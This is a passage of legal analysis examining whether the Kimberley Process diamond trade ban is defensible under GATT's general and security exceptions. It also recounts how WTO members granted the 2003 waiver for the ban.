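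The comparison addresses only part of the ruling. The Appellate Body condemned the American ban for the combined effect of several faults. One was the failure to negotiate. Another was that the United States shut out shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the boat had fished in the waters of an uncertified country, which the Appellate Body found hard to reconcile with the aim of saving turtles. N's diamonds are in the same position as that shrimp. Price describes this part of the ruling, then moves to the history of the negotiations without explaining how they cure this fault.

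The later ruling in the shrimp dispute also favours N. The United States kept the ban but rewrote the guidelines for applying it, and in 2001 the Appellate Body accepted the result. By then the United States had made real efforts to negotiate, and the Appellate Body did not require it to reach an agreement. The United States had also stopped requiring other countries to copy its own programme and would certify any programme "comparable in effectiveness". Under the new guidelines, even an uncertified country could ship shrimp if the exporter and a government official declared that the boat had used the right nets. The United States needed both the negotiations and this flexibility for its ban to be accepted. The diamond scheme has an excellent record of negotiation and lets each participant design its own controls, but it offers no flexibility to a country that stays outside.

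Feichtner's reply to Pauwelyn is consistent with this history. She accepts that an inclusive scheme may justify imposing trade restrictions on countries that never agreed to them. But the restrictions must still not discriminate unjustifiably, and a total ban arguably discriminates in this way if it gives those countries no chance to prove that their diamonds are conflict-free.

Openness also depends on who controls admission. In 2012, in a later dispute over tuna, the Appellate Body held that a dolphin-protection agreement was not open to all WTO members and so did not count as an international standard under the WTO's rules on technical standards. A new country could join only by invitation, and the existing parties decided on invitations by consensus. A panel would probably ask something similar about diamonds, although the question under Article XX is different. The Kimberley Process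 also decides by consensus, so one participant with a grudge could hold up a qualified applicant. N would have a much stronger case if it had applied and failed to get in than if it had never applied.

Open membership is therefore a good defence against a country that has weak controls and has made no effort to join, but it is probably not enough against N.

### What the club could change

The most useful change would be to accept equivalent controls from governments outside the scheme. Participants could admit diamonds from any country whose controls an independent assessor found as effective as the minimum requirements, provided that the country also published the same figures and gave the same notice of each parcel. Taiwan is a partial precedent. It is a WTO member but not a participant, and the Kimberley Process recognises its diamond-trading entity as meeting the minimum requirements.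 Well-run countries would lose their main commercial reason to join, so the club would lose some members and some influence. It would keep most of the pressure that its declared aim requires, because badly run countries, through which conflict diamonds are most likely to move, would feel as much pressure as before.

The club could go further and accept proof for single parcels, so that a mining company in a country with poor controls could hire auditors to follow its stones from the pit to the port. This would completely answer the objection about turtle-safe shrimp, but with much greater drawbacks for the club. The richest exporters would keep their access to the market and stop pressing their government to reform, while small diggers who couldn't afford an auditor would stay shut out. Forgers would also have more kinds of documents to forge. Requiring an official in the exporting country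 to countersign, as the American shrimp guidelines did, would keep the government involved and preserve some of the pressure on it to reform.

Fairer admission would barely reduce the scheme's pressure on outsiders. The scheme could set a deadline for deciding on applications, give written reasons for a refusal, and help poorer applicants build their controls while letting them continue trading for a period. Participants would lose the power to block an applicant for reasons unrelated to diamonds. Extending the ban to polished stones might even add to the pressure, because cutting centres outside the scheme could no longer sell their finished goods to participants. The extension would also make the moral claim more consistent, but the diamond industry would have to trace stones through cutting and polishing, where parcels are split and mixed.

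Narrowing the export ban would weaken the club more than any other change. To fit Article XX, participants would probably have to limit the ban to places where they had evidence that dealers mixed in conflict stones. A cutting centre that mines no diamonds depends on participants more as suppliers of rough diamonds than as buyers, so the threat of losing supply is the club's best means of getting it to join. To keep that threat against well-supervised centres too, participants will need a legal basis other than public morals or human life.

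## Testing the ban against the security exceptions

The security exceptions in GATT Article XXI could be that basis. The article has no chapeau, so a government relying on it does not have to explain why it treats one country worse than another. It also excuses "any action" of the kinds it covers, which might include refusing to sell rough diamonds to a peaceful, well-run cutting centre. However, it is difficult to show that the diamond ban is one of those kinds of action.

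Article XXI(a) lets a member withhold security information and is irrelevant to diamonds. Article XXI(b) lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also relate to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Article XXI(c) covers action that a member takes "in pursuance of its obligations under the United Nations Charter" to maintain peace and security.

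The nuclear exception, in Article XXI(b)(i), does not apply because diamonds are not fissionable. The military exception, in Article XXI(b)(ii), is closer, because besides the arms trade it covers trade in other goods carried on "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". A rebel commander who sells diamonds to buy rifles is arguably trading in other goods to supply his army, if a rebel force counts as a military establishment. But the words more naturally describe goods an army receives, such as boots and fuel, than goods it sells. Even read generously, the exception would cover only conflict diamonds and perhaps stones that might be conflict diamonds. It would hardly cover stones from Country N, which is peaceful, and it would not cover the export ban, since a dealer in Antwerp who sells rough stones to a cutter in N is not supplying an army.

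### What the United Nations ordered

The Security Council can bind every UN member by a decision under Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to peace. It used this power against conflict diamonds before the Kimberley Process existed. Resolution 1173 of June 1998 required all states to prohibit imports of Angolan diamonds without a certificate of origin from the Angolan government. Resolution 1306 of July 2000 required them to prohibit imports of rough diamonds from Sierra Leone, except stones that its government certified once its certificate system was working. A country that turned back an uncertified Angolan diamond in 2000 was carrying out a Charter duty, so Article XXI(c) excused the refusal.

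These embargoes would not excuse refusing diamonds from Country N. Each applied to diamonds from a single country, and neither restricted sales of rough diamonds to anyone. They were also ending as the certification scheme began. The Council lifted the Angolan embargo in December 2002, after the war there ended, and let the one on Sierra Leone lapse in June 2003. A similar ban on Liberian diamonds lasted until 2007.

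The UN's support for certification was weaker. The General Assembly unanimously adopted resolution 55/56 in December 2000, calling on members to devise "effective and pragmatic measures" against the trade in conflict diamonds and suggesting an international certification scheme as one of them. The Assembly can only make recommendations on such matters. The resolution is also hard to use as a justification for departing from GATT, because Feichtner cites it as an early statement that certification should be consistent with trade law.

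The Security Council adopted resolution 1459 on 28 January 2003, four weeks after the scheme began. The resolution strongly supported the scheme and urged all states to take part, but it did not order them to join or to stop trading with countries that stayed out. Governments could therefore ignore it without breaching the Charter, unlike resolution 1173, which was binding.

Pauwelyn nevertheless argued in 2003 that Article XXI(c) covers the ban, and thought the Council's explicit support strengthened the case. The wording somewhat supports his view, because a government can act "in pursuance of" a duty without doing exactly what the duty requires. A defender of the scheme could say that smugglers evaded the embargo on Sierra Leone by passing its stones off as another country's, so requiring certificates for every country's diamonds would help enforce the embargo.

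Feichtner replies that only a binding duty counts, citing the word "obligations" and the freedom a member gains once it qualifies. Because the exception then allows "any action", a loose reading would excuse almost any trade ban that a UN body had praised. Her reading is the better one. The argument about smuggling doesn't justify the ban either, because it covers only imports, and only while an embargo is in force.

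The United States Congress seems to have taken a similar view. In April 2003 it passed the Clean Diamond Trade Act to implement the scheme. The act was to take effect only once the president certified that a WTO waiver or an applicable Security Council decision under Chapter VII was in force. The Security Council had adopted Resolution 1459 nearly three months earlier, but it was not a Chapter VII decision.

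The Security Council could still bring the whole ban under Article XXI(c) by ordering states to trade rough diamonds only within the scheme. It would have to find that the trade threatened peace, and any of its five permanent members could veto the decision.

### Whose security a distant war threatens

Article XXI(b)(iii), the exception for wars and emergencies, does not require a UN decision, but a member can use it only to protect "its" essential security interests. Most diamond buyers live far from the wars the scheme was meant to stop. Writers on the waiver therefore disagreed about whether a civil war in Sierra Leone or Angola could affect the essential security of Belgium or Japan.

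Pauwelyn thought that Article XXI(b) could also justify the ban. He collected references linking the diamond trade to international terrorism, which can threaten an importing country directly. Feichtner finds it implausible that the EU's measures are essential to its member states' own security, particularly because the scheme does not list fighting terrorism among its aims. She notes that Gray was also sceptical.

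Governments had made similar claims before the WTO existed. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024), a law review article, describes two. In 1961 Ghana defended its boycott of Portuguese goods by saying that the conflict in Angola, then a Portuguese colony, endangered peace across Africa and therefore Ghana's own security. In 1982 Australia and Canada joined the European Community in banning imports from Argentina after it invaded the Falkland Islands, although the fighting was thousands of kilometres from either country. These episodes suggest that a country can claim a security interest in a war without fighting in it or being near it. But no panel ruled on either measure, and both targeted a party to the conflict, whereas the diamond ban also affects countries that are not involved in any conflict.

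The security claim is stronger for some participants than for others. Fighting connected with Sierra Leone's war spilled into Guinea in 2000 and 2001, so Guinea could easily have argued that the rebels' diamond income threatened its territory. Belgium would have needed more steps to link the diamonds to its own security, and Japan more still. Each WTO member may protect only its own essential security, so the other participants cannot rely on Guinea's argument.

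### What the panels decided

A panel first interpreted Article XXI in 2019, in a case that began after relations between Russia and Ukraine collapsed in 2014. Russia restricted the passage of Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic, making lorries and trains detour through Belarus and barring some goods altogether. Ukraine complained, and 17 other members took part as third parties, according to the panel's report, WTO's *Russia* (2019). Russia argued that the panel had no power to examine a security measure, and did not contest Ukraine's claims of breach.

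*International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints the panel's reasoning. The panel held that adjudicators must decide objectively whether a war or emergency exists and whether the member acted during it. It accepted that the words "which it considers" could, grammatically, let a member decide everything in Article XXI(b), including whether there is an emergency. But it reasoned that the drafters added the list of situations to limit members' discretion, and that the list would limit nothing if each member decided for itself whether its case was on it.

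It defined war as armed conflict, including fighting between a government and armed groups inside one country. An "emergency in international relations" also covers latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, and general instability "engulfing or surrounding a state". Political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they affect defence, military interests, or law and public order.

The panel gave members much more freedom on the rest of the exception. A member generally defines its own essential security interests, which concern protecting its territory and people from external threats and keeping order at home. It must do so in good faith and describe them well enough to show they are genuine. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more detail the member must give. The measure must have a plausible connection to those interests. If it does, the member alone judges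 whether the measure is necessary.

Russia won under this test. The UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict. In those circumstances, the panel thought Russia's vague account of its interests was "minimally satisfactory". Restrictions on traffic near a disputed border were plausibly connected to those interests. Neither side appealed, and the Dispute Settlement Body adopted the report on 26 April 2019.

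In 2020, a second panel applied the same test to a dispute about pirated television. Saudi Arabia had cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar in June 2017, accusing it of supporting terrorism. A pirate broadcaster called beoutQ then began showing programmes owned by beIN, a sports network based in Qatar. Qatar complained under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS), which has a security exception with the same wording. Saudi Arabia had made it almost impossible for beIN to hire Saudi lawyers, and it had not prosecuted beoutQ.

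The panel found that the rupture was an emergency, that Saudi Arabia had acted during it, and that protecting the country from terrorism and extremism was a clear enough security interest. The extracts in Weiler and colleagues show that the panel did not require a very precise description of that interest, because the description mainly serves as a benchmark for testing the measures. Denying beIN access to Saudi lawyers was plausibly part of a policy of ending contact between Saudis and Qataris, so the panel excused it. The panel did not excuse Saudi Arabia's failure to punish a pirate, which did nothing to reduce contact with Qatar and also harmed rights holders from other countries. Saudi Arabia appealed in July 2020, when the Appellate Body could no longer hear cases. The two countries later reconciled and ended the dispute in 2022, and the report was never adopted.

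In December 2022 panels ruled against the United States in five reports. Four of them, in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye, concerned the tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium that the United States had introduced in 2018. American officials had argued that imports, driven by global excess capacity, were weakening industries that national defence depended on. The panels held that an emergency must be comparable to war in its effect on international relations, and that excess capacity in steel and aluminium was not. They therefore did not need to decide whether the tariffs were plausibly connected to American security.

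The fifth report concerned a 2020 American rule requiring goods made in Hong Kong to be marked as coming from China. The United States justified the rule by pointing to the loss of freedoms and autonomy in Hong Kong. The panel looked for a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between the governments concerned. It found neither, since the governments had continued to trade and cooperate in many areas.

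Of the seven panel reports on the security exceptions from 2019 to 2022, only the one on Russia has been adopted. The United States blocked the five reports against it by appealing them in January 2023, and in 2025 it doubled its steel and aluminium tariffs to 50%. But all seven panels reviewed whether the exception applied, and none accepted that a country could end the case just by invoking it.

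### The diamond ban under the panels' test

Suppose Country N had taken the EU to a panel early in 2003 and the EU had relied on Article XXI(b)(iii). Rebels were fighting in Liberia, and armed groups were still active in the eastern Congo. Under the 2019 panel's definition, such conflicts count as war even though they are fought mostly inside one country. The EU had also put its ban into effect during these conflicts.

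N would reply that these were not the EU's wars. The EU might succeed on the wording alone, because the exception requires that a member act "in time of war" but doesn't state that the war must involve or adjoin that member. The panel in the Russian case had no reason to decide this point, since the fighting was next to the member that acted.

The EU would have more trouble identifying an essential security interest of its own, and would most likely lose on this point. Russia could be vague about its interest because the conflict was at its border, but a panel would expect a government thousands of kilometres away to be more specific. The EU could point to terrorist finance, or to British soldiers who had recently served in Sierra Leone, but it would need evidence that rebel diamond sales endangered people or territory in Europe. The scheme's declared purpose of preventing wars and atrocities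 in producing countries is a good reason to stop buying conflict diamonds, but it would not be enough because it concerns other people's security.

If the panel did accept a European security interest, N's position would be much worse than under the general exceptions. Under the general exceptions, N could propose that the EU accept N's equivalent controls, and could complain under the chapeau that the EU discriminated against a country with clean diamonds. Under the security exceptions, the EU would decide for itself what was necessary, and N would have to show that no government could plausibly think the ban protected European security.

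The EU could answer that smugglers look for markets outside the scheme, so closing all of them reduces rebel income. This is a weak reason for excluding N, which has good controls, but it may be enough to pass a plausibility test. The import ban is certainly more closely related to its aim than Saudi Arabia's tolerance of a television pirate was to its own. The EU could also defend the export ban by arguing that the threat of losing supply brings outsiders under common supervision. A panel might find that link too remote, but N could not count on such a finding.

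A participant with a real security interest would therefore have far more freedom under Article XXI(b)(iii) than under Article XX. In 2001, for example, Guinea could probably have refused diamonds from almost anywhere. Most participants have no such interest, so the exception doesn't help them.

The ban's duration is another problem. The panel in the Saudi case accepted that a continuing measure was "taken in time of" an emergency that was also continuing. The panels did not decide whether a lawful measure stays lawful once the emergency ends. The Kimberley ban has no end date, and Sierra Leone and Liberia have been at peace for more than 20 years. A government defending the ban today would need to identify a current war that diamonds help pay for and explain how that war threatens its own security.

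### Who judges a member's security

The American government rejects this test. In a paper on WTO reform, the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR 2025) argues that judgements about security are subjective, so only the member concerned can decide which of its interests are essential and how to protect them. On this view, the words "which it considers" apply to the whole of Article XXI(b), including its list of situations, and a panel could only record that the member had invoked the exception.

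If that is right, the EU could defend the diamond ban in a single sentence, without naming a war or explaining why a war in Africa threatened Europe.

The American reading had support as early as 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained to the GATT members about American export controls. One delegate said that every country must be the judge "in the last resort" of its own security, and the members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. When the Dispute Settlement Body adopted the Russian report in 2019, the American representative claimed that every WTO member whose security measures had been challenged had taken the same position, including the EU and Canada. The representative also objected that the panel had dismissed the broader reading of the text in two sentences and had then argued the case on Russia's behalf.

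That last criticism is fair. Russia had described the emergency partly through a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, and the panel supplied much of the argument that Russia's measures were justified. But this is a reason for panels to demand more from a government that invokes the exception, rather than nothing.

The textual argument is weaker. As the panel pointed out, the list in Article XXI(b) would serve no purpose if members could decide for themselves whether it applied. The history of the text also favours review. In 1947 American officials debated whether an international organisation should be able to review parts of the exception, and those in favour won a vote. Later that year, when a Dutch delegate asked what the American draft meant, the American delegate replied that an exception for any measure relating to a member's security "would permit anything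 under the sun". The drafters had therefore tried to cover real security needs without letting countries use security as a pretext for protecting their industries.

Later practice does not establish the United States' view that the security exception is entirely self-judging. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* argues that cases from 1949 to 1982 fail to support that view. In 1949, for example, the members voted on Czechoslovakia's complaint instead of treating the American invocation of the exception as final. The panel in the Russian case surveyed the record and found no common understanding of the exception among members. Canada, the EU and Russia all welcomed the panel's reasoning, although Russia had denied that the panel could review its measures at all.

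American officials also point out that many bilateral and regional trade agreements let each government judge its own security needs. Some do, but their negotiators wrote that choice into the text. The United States and Peru, for example, added a footnote to their trade agreement requiring a tribunal to find that the security exception applies whenever a party invokes it. GATT has no such footnote, and its security exception includes a list of qualifying situations that many newer agreements omit.

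The practical case for the American position is stronger. No government is likely to give up a measure it considers vital to its security because three trade experts disagree, and the American response to the steel rulings supports this. But the steel tariffs also show that, without review, a government could call any industry essential to defence, or any economic quarrel an emergency, and escape its trade commitments. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free trade, warns that exceptions would then become the rule. A panel's finding may not change the measure, but other members can learn from it whether the security claim meets the terms they agreed to.

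### The proposals of 2024 to 2026

The United States has asked WTO members to change the result by adopting an authoritative interpretation, an official reading of a WTO agreement that binds panels. In December 2024, under President Biden, it coupled this request with another remedy, the non-violation complaint. A member may bring one when a lawful measure deprives it of a benefit it could reasonably expect from the agreement. If it wins, it can seek compensation, but the other side does not have to withdraw the measure.

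In Country N's case, the EU could keep its diamond ban without defending its security judgement. N would argue that the ban had cost it 10 million dollars a year in sales that it could reasonably have expected when the EU made its trade commitments, and it would have to prove that the expectation was reasonable. If N won, the EU might lower tariffs on other goods from N to make up for the loss. This would suit a closed trading club whose members cared more about keeping their ban than about the cost.

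The Trump administration renewed the request for an interpretation in March 2026. Under USTR's *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), each member would determine both whether its action is necessary and whether one of the listed situations exists, and panels would only "note the invocation". The proposal covers the security exceptions for goods, services and intellectual property. It does not mention non-violation complaints, and *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2026) asks whether the new administration still considers them the proper remedy. Without that remedy, N would get a report recording the EU's invocation but have no way to seek compensation.

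Another compromise would end review of security measures but let any member hurt by one retaliate at once. N could then raise tariffs on European goods without first winning a case. This would be faster than the present system, but a small country's tariffs might do little to change EU policy. The threat of retaliation would matter more to a club that shut out a large economy.

An authoritative interpretation formally needs the support of three-fourths of WTO members, and Feichtner noted in 2008 that members had never adopted one. That was unlikely to change when trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. Farge's *WTO chair rules out reform deal at next major meeting, document shows* (2025) had reported that the ambassador leading the reform talks had ruled out a deal at the meeting. Policy Interns' *Wishing to Overhaul American-Led WTO Reform Post-MC14* (2026) lists ending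 the review of security measures among the American goals there and reports that the talks produced relatively little.

The participants would also have reason to hesitate before supporting the American proposal. It would protect the diamond ban against N's complaint, but it would equally protect N if N blocked European goods in retaliation and called that a security measure. The EU could not ask a panel to decide whether N's claim was genuine, even if N faced no war or emergency.

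## Choosing a legal instrument and getting a waiver adopted

In 2002 the governments in the Kimberley Process could not know how a WTO panel would interpret the GATT exceptions, and the export ban was the hardest part of their scheme to defend. They could accept that risk or seek stronger legal protection through the WTO, the Security Council or an agreement among themselves.

| Instrument | Who must agree | How long it lasts | Whom it binds |
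|---|---|---|---|
| General or security exceptions | Nobody beforehand | As long as the ban meets the exception's terms | Nobody, until members adopt a panel report, and then only the parties to that dispute |
| Waiver (Article IX:3) | Three-fourths of WTO members; in practice, consensus | Until a stated end date, which members can extend | All WTO members, who lose their claim against the governments it covers |
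| Authoritative interpretation (Article IX:2) | Three-fourths of WTO members | Indefinitely | All WTO members and all panels |
| Amendment (Article X) | Two-thirds of members must ratify, or all of them to change the most-favoured-nation rule | Indefinitely | In most cases, only the members that ratify |
| Security Council decision under Chapter VII | Nine of the Council's 15 members, with no veto | Until the Council ends it or a set date passes | All UN members |
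| Agreement among participants | The participants | As long as they choose | Only the participants |

An agreement among participants is the easiest to get, but it would not bind Country N. The Security Council needed nine votes to bind almost every country, and it looked sympathetic. The United Nations reported that the Council had voted unanimously for resolution 1459, which expressed support for the scheme. But an order to trade only within the scheme would have made it compulsory, and the participants had not made it compulsory even for themselves at Interlaken.

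Members could have used an authoritative interpretation to tell panels how to read an exception, and would never have had to return to the question. But Article IX:2 forbids members to use interpretations to get around the amendment procedure, so an interpretation has to be a reading of the existing text. Article XXI could not easily be read as covering clean diamonds from a peaceful country.

Members can change the text openly by amendment, but this is very slow. In December 2005 they agreed to amend TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement, to make it easier to export cheap medicines. Feichtner records that they set a ratification deadline of December 2007 and then moved it to the end of 2009. The amendment took effect only in January 2017. An amendment adding a diamond exception to Article XX would also have applied only to the members that ratified it, so Country N could have refused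 and kept its claims.

### The Montreal Protocol relied on the exceptions

The general exceptions are the easiest legal basis to use, and one large trading club, the Montreal Protocol, had already relied on them. Under this 1987 treaty, governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. From 1990 its parties had to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to non-parties as well. They did not ask for a waiver. During the negotiations a GATT official advised that the general exceptions could cover the bans, though only the GATT members could settle the matter. No government has brought a case against the bans.

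The ozone treaty was easier to defend than the diamond scheme. CFCs damage the ozone layer wherever they are released, so a country that refused to trade in them was protecting its own people's health. The parties had also bound themselves to cut their own production and consumption. A non-party could keep trading if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the treaty's controls and had supplied the data to prove it. A similar rule in the diamond scheme would have let Country N keep selling diamonds to Antwerp.

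The negotiators in 1987 also faced less legal risk. Until the WTO replaced the old GATT system in 1995, a government that lost a case could block the panel's report. By 2002 it no longer could, and the shrimp case had just shown how closely the Appellate Body would examine a ban on uncertified imports. The lack of a challenge to the Montreal Protocol is therefore only weak evidence that its bans were lawful, especially as every UN member had joined by 2009, leaving no non-party to complain. The legality of such bans may come up again in 2033, when parties to a later amendment on HFC refrigerants must stop trading in them with non-parties.

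### How members grant a waiver

Article IX:3 allows a waiver only in "exceptional circumstances", but Feichtner notes that members have never defined the phrase and that it has not limited what they waive. Between 1995 and September 2002, members made 138 decisions to grant or extend waivers. The largest group gave governments time to fit their tariff commitments to new customs codes, a less exceptional circumstance than wars funded by diamonds.

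A waiver request about trade in goods goes first to the Council for Trade in Goods, which includes all WTO members. That council has up to 90 days to consider the request before reporting to the Ministerial Conference, the WTO's highest body. Between ministerial meetings, the General Council, made up of the members' ambassadors, decides instead. Members must give each waiver an end date and review it annually if it lasts more than a year.

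If a waiver request came to a vote, three-fourths of all members would have to vote in favour, so an absence would have the same effect as a vote against. The WTO reached 166 members when Timor-Leste joined in August 2024. Three-fourths of 166 is 124.5, so a request would need 125 votes, or 126 if a 167th member joined. The EU and its 27 states are all members, but together they may cast only 27 votes. That leaves 165 votes in all, and a request would fail if 41 of them were not cast in favour.

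A closed trading club could hardly win such a vote alone. The Kimberley participants represent 86 countries. Even if all 86 belonged to the WTO and voted together, they would need votes from at least 39 countries outside the scheme.

WTO members have avoided voting on waivers. They voted routinely under the old GATT, but in November 1995 the General Council agreed, in a statement (WT/L/93), to seek consensus first and vote only if it could not be reached. Any member may still ask for a vote when the decision comes up, but governments prefer not to, since a government that outvotes others on one issue may be outvoted on the next.

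### How the diamond governments got theirs

The Kimberley Process held a workshop on WTO conformity from 15 to 17 February 2002, nearly nine months before the waiver was requested. Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone submitted the request on 11 November, six days after the Interlaken Declaration and less than two months before the scheme was due to start. Canada had recently begun mining diamonds, Japan was a major buyer, and diamonds had helped pay for a civil war in Sierra Leone.

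By the time the Goods Council first discussed the request on 22 November, Australia, Brazil, the Philippines, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates had joined as sponsors. One of these new sponsors, the Emirates, was on Price's list of potential complainants.

According to the WTO minutes of that meeting, Canada argued for the waiver on legal as well as humanitarian grounds. Its delegate called the ban on trade with non-participants essential to the scheme, and warned that without a waiver the sponsors could not be certain that no one would challenge it. The United States supported the request in principle. It also asked to hear from any WTO member that traded in rough diamonds but had not said it would join the scheme. Such a member had the most reason to object.

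None spoke up. No delegation criticized the ban itself, and Korea accepted that the circumstances were exceptional. But nine delegations, including the European Communities (EC, as the EU was then called at the WTO), Switzerland, India and China, wanted more time or more talks. The Czech Republic hoped for a solution that all participants could share. The chairman suggested that Canada hold consultations.

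By Feichtner's account, thirty delegations took part in consultations on 16 January 2003, the Goods Council returned to the request on 23 January, and an informal meeting open to all members followed on 18 February. On 26 February the Goods Council sent a revised draft to the General Council for adoption. The WTO's *Report (2003) of the Council for Trade in Goods* (2003) lists eleven sponsors by then, Israel, Korea and the United States having joined.

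The diamond trade was delighted. In *WTO Approves Kimberley Waiver*, Even Zohar (2003) wrote of "unprecedented speed" and thought the number of sponsors had mattered considerably. Eli Izhakoff, then chairman of the World Diamond Council, told JCK that the industry could now build "a system that has real teeth". The General Council approved the waiver on 15 May, a step Even Zohar had expected to be a formality.

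The whole process took 185 days. The Goods Council took 107 days from the request, or 96 from its first discussion, so it exceeded the 90-day limit on either count, even though no member opposed the waiver. The scheme had been running for four and a half months when members adopted the waiver, and they backdated it to 1 January.

Eleven sponsors were enough because nobody objected. JCK gave the WTO's membership in February 2003 as 145, so approval by vote would have required 109 members. Producers outside the scheme accounted for very little of the world's diamonds, and a government that feared exclusion could apply to join. Such a government had little to gain from fighting publicly to keep trading in diamonds that most people associated with massacres.

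### Why the EC and Switzerland signed up

The EC and Switzerland believed that the exceptions already made the ban lawful. The EC also had reason to think that few countries would remain outside the scheme to complain. When the European Commission (2002) proposed the diamond regulation, it expected every country that produced or traded rough diamonds to take part.

In November the EC's delegate told the Goods Council that the waiver request raised "important and sensitive issues", but did not name them. One was probably the precedent a waiver would set for environmental treaties. WTO members had been negotiating since 2001 on how trade rules relate to the trade measures in those treaties, and the EC wanted the two bodies of law to support each other. If governments needed a waiver for a diamond scheme that the UN had praised, an opponent could argue that they also needed one for the trade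 measures in environmental treaties.

During the waiver talks, the EC also made its own law easier to defend. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 254/2003* (2003), dated 11 February, amended the diamond regulation so that it could cover every WTO member that met the scheme's requirements. The change matters most for a member such as Taiwan, which belongs to the WTO as a customs territory but which most governments do not recognise as a state.

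The General Council settled the disagreement in the waiver's preamble, where members noted that they were granting the waiver for legal certainty, without prejudging whether the bans were already lawful. The EC and Switzerland could therefore accept its protection without admitting that they needed it. Any member could be covered by notifying the WTO. Feichtner dates the EC and Swiss notifications to 6 and 8 May, a week before the General Council adopted the waiver. By December eight more members had notified the WTO, including Taiwan, Hungary and Mauritius.

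Staying out of the waiver would have been a strange risk for the EC. Antwerp was the centre of the rough-diamond trade, so if the other big markets were covered and Europe was not, the EC would have been the obvious target for a legal challenge by an excluded exporter. To be covered, it only had to send a letter. The EU's trade commissioner, Pascal Lamy, even presented the result as a success for the European view. Agence Europe's *EU welcomes green light for "Kimberly" programme on war diamonds* (2003) quotes him calling it a "clear demonstration of coherency in international rules".

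### When someone objects

Consensus is much harder to reach when a waiver threatens a powerful industry. While the diamond request was pending, WTO members were arguing about medicines. Poor countries that could not make their own drugs wanted to buy cheap copies from abroad, but under TRIPS a government that overrode a patent had to do so mainly to supply its home market. In December 2002 the United States blocked a draft waiver because it wanted a shorter list of diseases. Its objection delayed the waiver by eight months. Members adopted the same text in August 2003, after the General Council's chairman read out a statement that they would use the system in good faith and not for commercial ends.

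The dispute over COVID-19 patents lasted longer. On 2 October 2020 India and South Africa asked members to waive TRIPS rules on patents, copyright, industrial designs and trade secrets for all products needed against the disease. More than 100 governments supported the idea. The EU, Switzerland and Britain, which all have large drug companies, opposed it. The United States supported a waiver only from May 2021, and only for vaccines. The 90-day period expired at the end of 2020 without agreement, and the talks continued.

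Members adopted a decision on 17 June 2022, after 623 days, more than three times as long as the diamond waiver had taken. The decision left out most of the original request. For five years, it lets developing countries override patents on COVID-19 vaccines and export more of the vaccines they make. Members gave themselves six months to decide whether to add tests and treatments, but never agreed to add them. The supporters never forced a vote. They would have needed 123 votes from the 164 members and could not count on getting them.

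A government can also wait until it loses a case and then ask for a waiver, as the EC did over bananas. The Appellate Body had ruled against the EC's preferences for bananas from African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, and in 2001 members granted waivers that let the EC keep the preferences for a limited time. But the EC had to seek consensus from governments that had already won their case. This put it in a weaker bargaining position than the governments that sought the Kimberley waiver, which asked before anyone had a ruling to bargain with.

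### Was it wise to ask?

Pauwelyn thought the governments should not have asked for a waiver at all. He argued that the WTO agreement is one treaty among equals, and that governments treat trade law as superior when they seek WTO members' permission to act against war crimes. He spoke of a WTO "superiority complex". He also feared that a waiver could make similar measures harder to defend, because it suggests that they would otherwise be illegal. Governments that dislike a proposed treaty on human rights or the environment could, he feared, also use WTO law as an excuse to weaken it.

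His alternative was an authoritative interpretation under which panels would presume that Article XXI covers any trade restriction necessary to implement the Kimberley Process. Nadakavukaren Schefer also saw the waiver as a missed opportunity. If members would not adopt an interpretation, critics of the waiver preferred to leave the question to panels, whose rulings could have clarified how far the general exceptions protect human rights measures.

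The diamond scheme is weak evidence that trade law weakens other agreements, because its negotiators worried about the WTO for most of 2002 and still kept the full ban on trade with outsiders. Pauwelyn's point about presumed illegality is stronger, and the EC evidently took it seriously, since the preamble contains a disclaimer. Even with the disclaimer, a future complainant could ask why eleven governments sought a waiver if they didn't need one.

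Feichtner defends the waiver first for its legal certainty. A waiver suspends the obligation itself, whereas an informal promise among members not to sue one another over diamonds would not bind a panel or stop a private trader from suing in a country whose courts apply WTO law. She thinks this certainty matters most to poorer countries, because litigation is expensive even for the winner and a richer government can use the threat of a case to extract concessions.

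American law shows that legal certainty also mattered to a rich country. The Clean Diamond Trade Act took effect only after President Bush certified on 29 July that the WTO waiver was in force (White House, *Waiver Concerning the Clean Diamond Trade Act*, 2003). Congress also provided that the act would stop applying if the waiver ended and no binding Security Council decision replaced it, so a good argument under Article XX would not have been enough.

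Feichtner's other main argument is that the Kimberley Process is better placed than a panel of trade specialists to assess the ban, because it brings together governments, the diamond industry and campaigners. To apply the exceptions, a panel would have to judge whether certification keeps money from rebels and whether a total ban on outsiders is necessary. By granting a waiver, WTO members leave these questions to the scheme. The members can also consider whether the scheme deserves support, whereas a panel may only interpret the law.

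This partly answers Pauwelyn's complaint about superiority. Feichtner argues that if governments make no political choice between two sets of rules, the set with stronger enforcement will usually prevail, and that is most likely the WTO's. If the diamond governments had refused on principle to request a waiver, they would have left the decision to a WTO panel.

The diamond talks only partly met this ideal. Governments made the decision, but mostly in informal meetings. In the public discussion of November 2002, no delegate asked whether the ban would hurt rebels or how it would affect a peaceful country outside the scheme. Feichtner admits that members often bargain over waivers instead of debating them. She suggests holding more of the talks in formal meetings and inviting other international institutions to observe and comment.

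The case for a waiver is stronger than the case for an interpretation. A waiver suspends a rule in one case, and a government with doubts can let it pass because it has an end date and can carry conditions. An interpretation states what the rule means, so a government that sympathized with Sierra Leone might still have blocked a broad reading of the security exceptions for fear of how other governments would use it. The panel rulings since 2019 make Pauwelyn's proposed reading even harder to defend.

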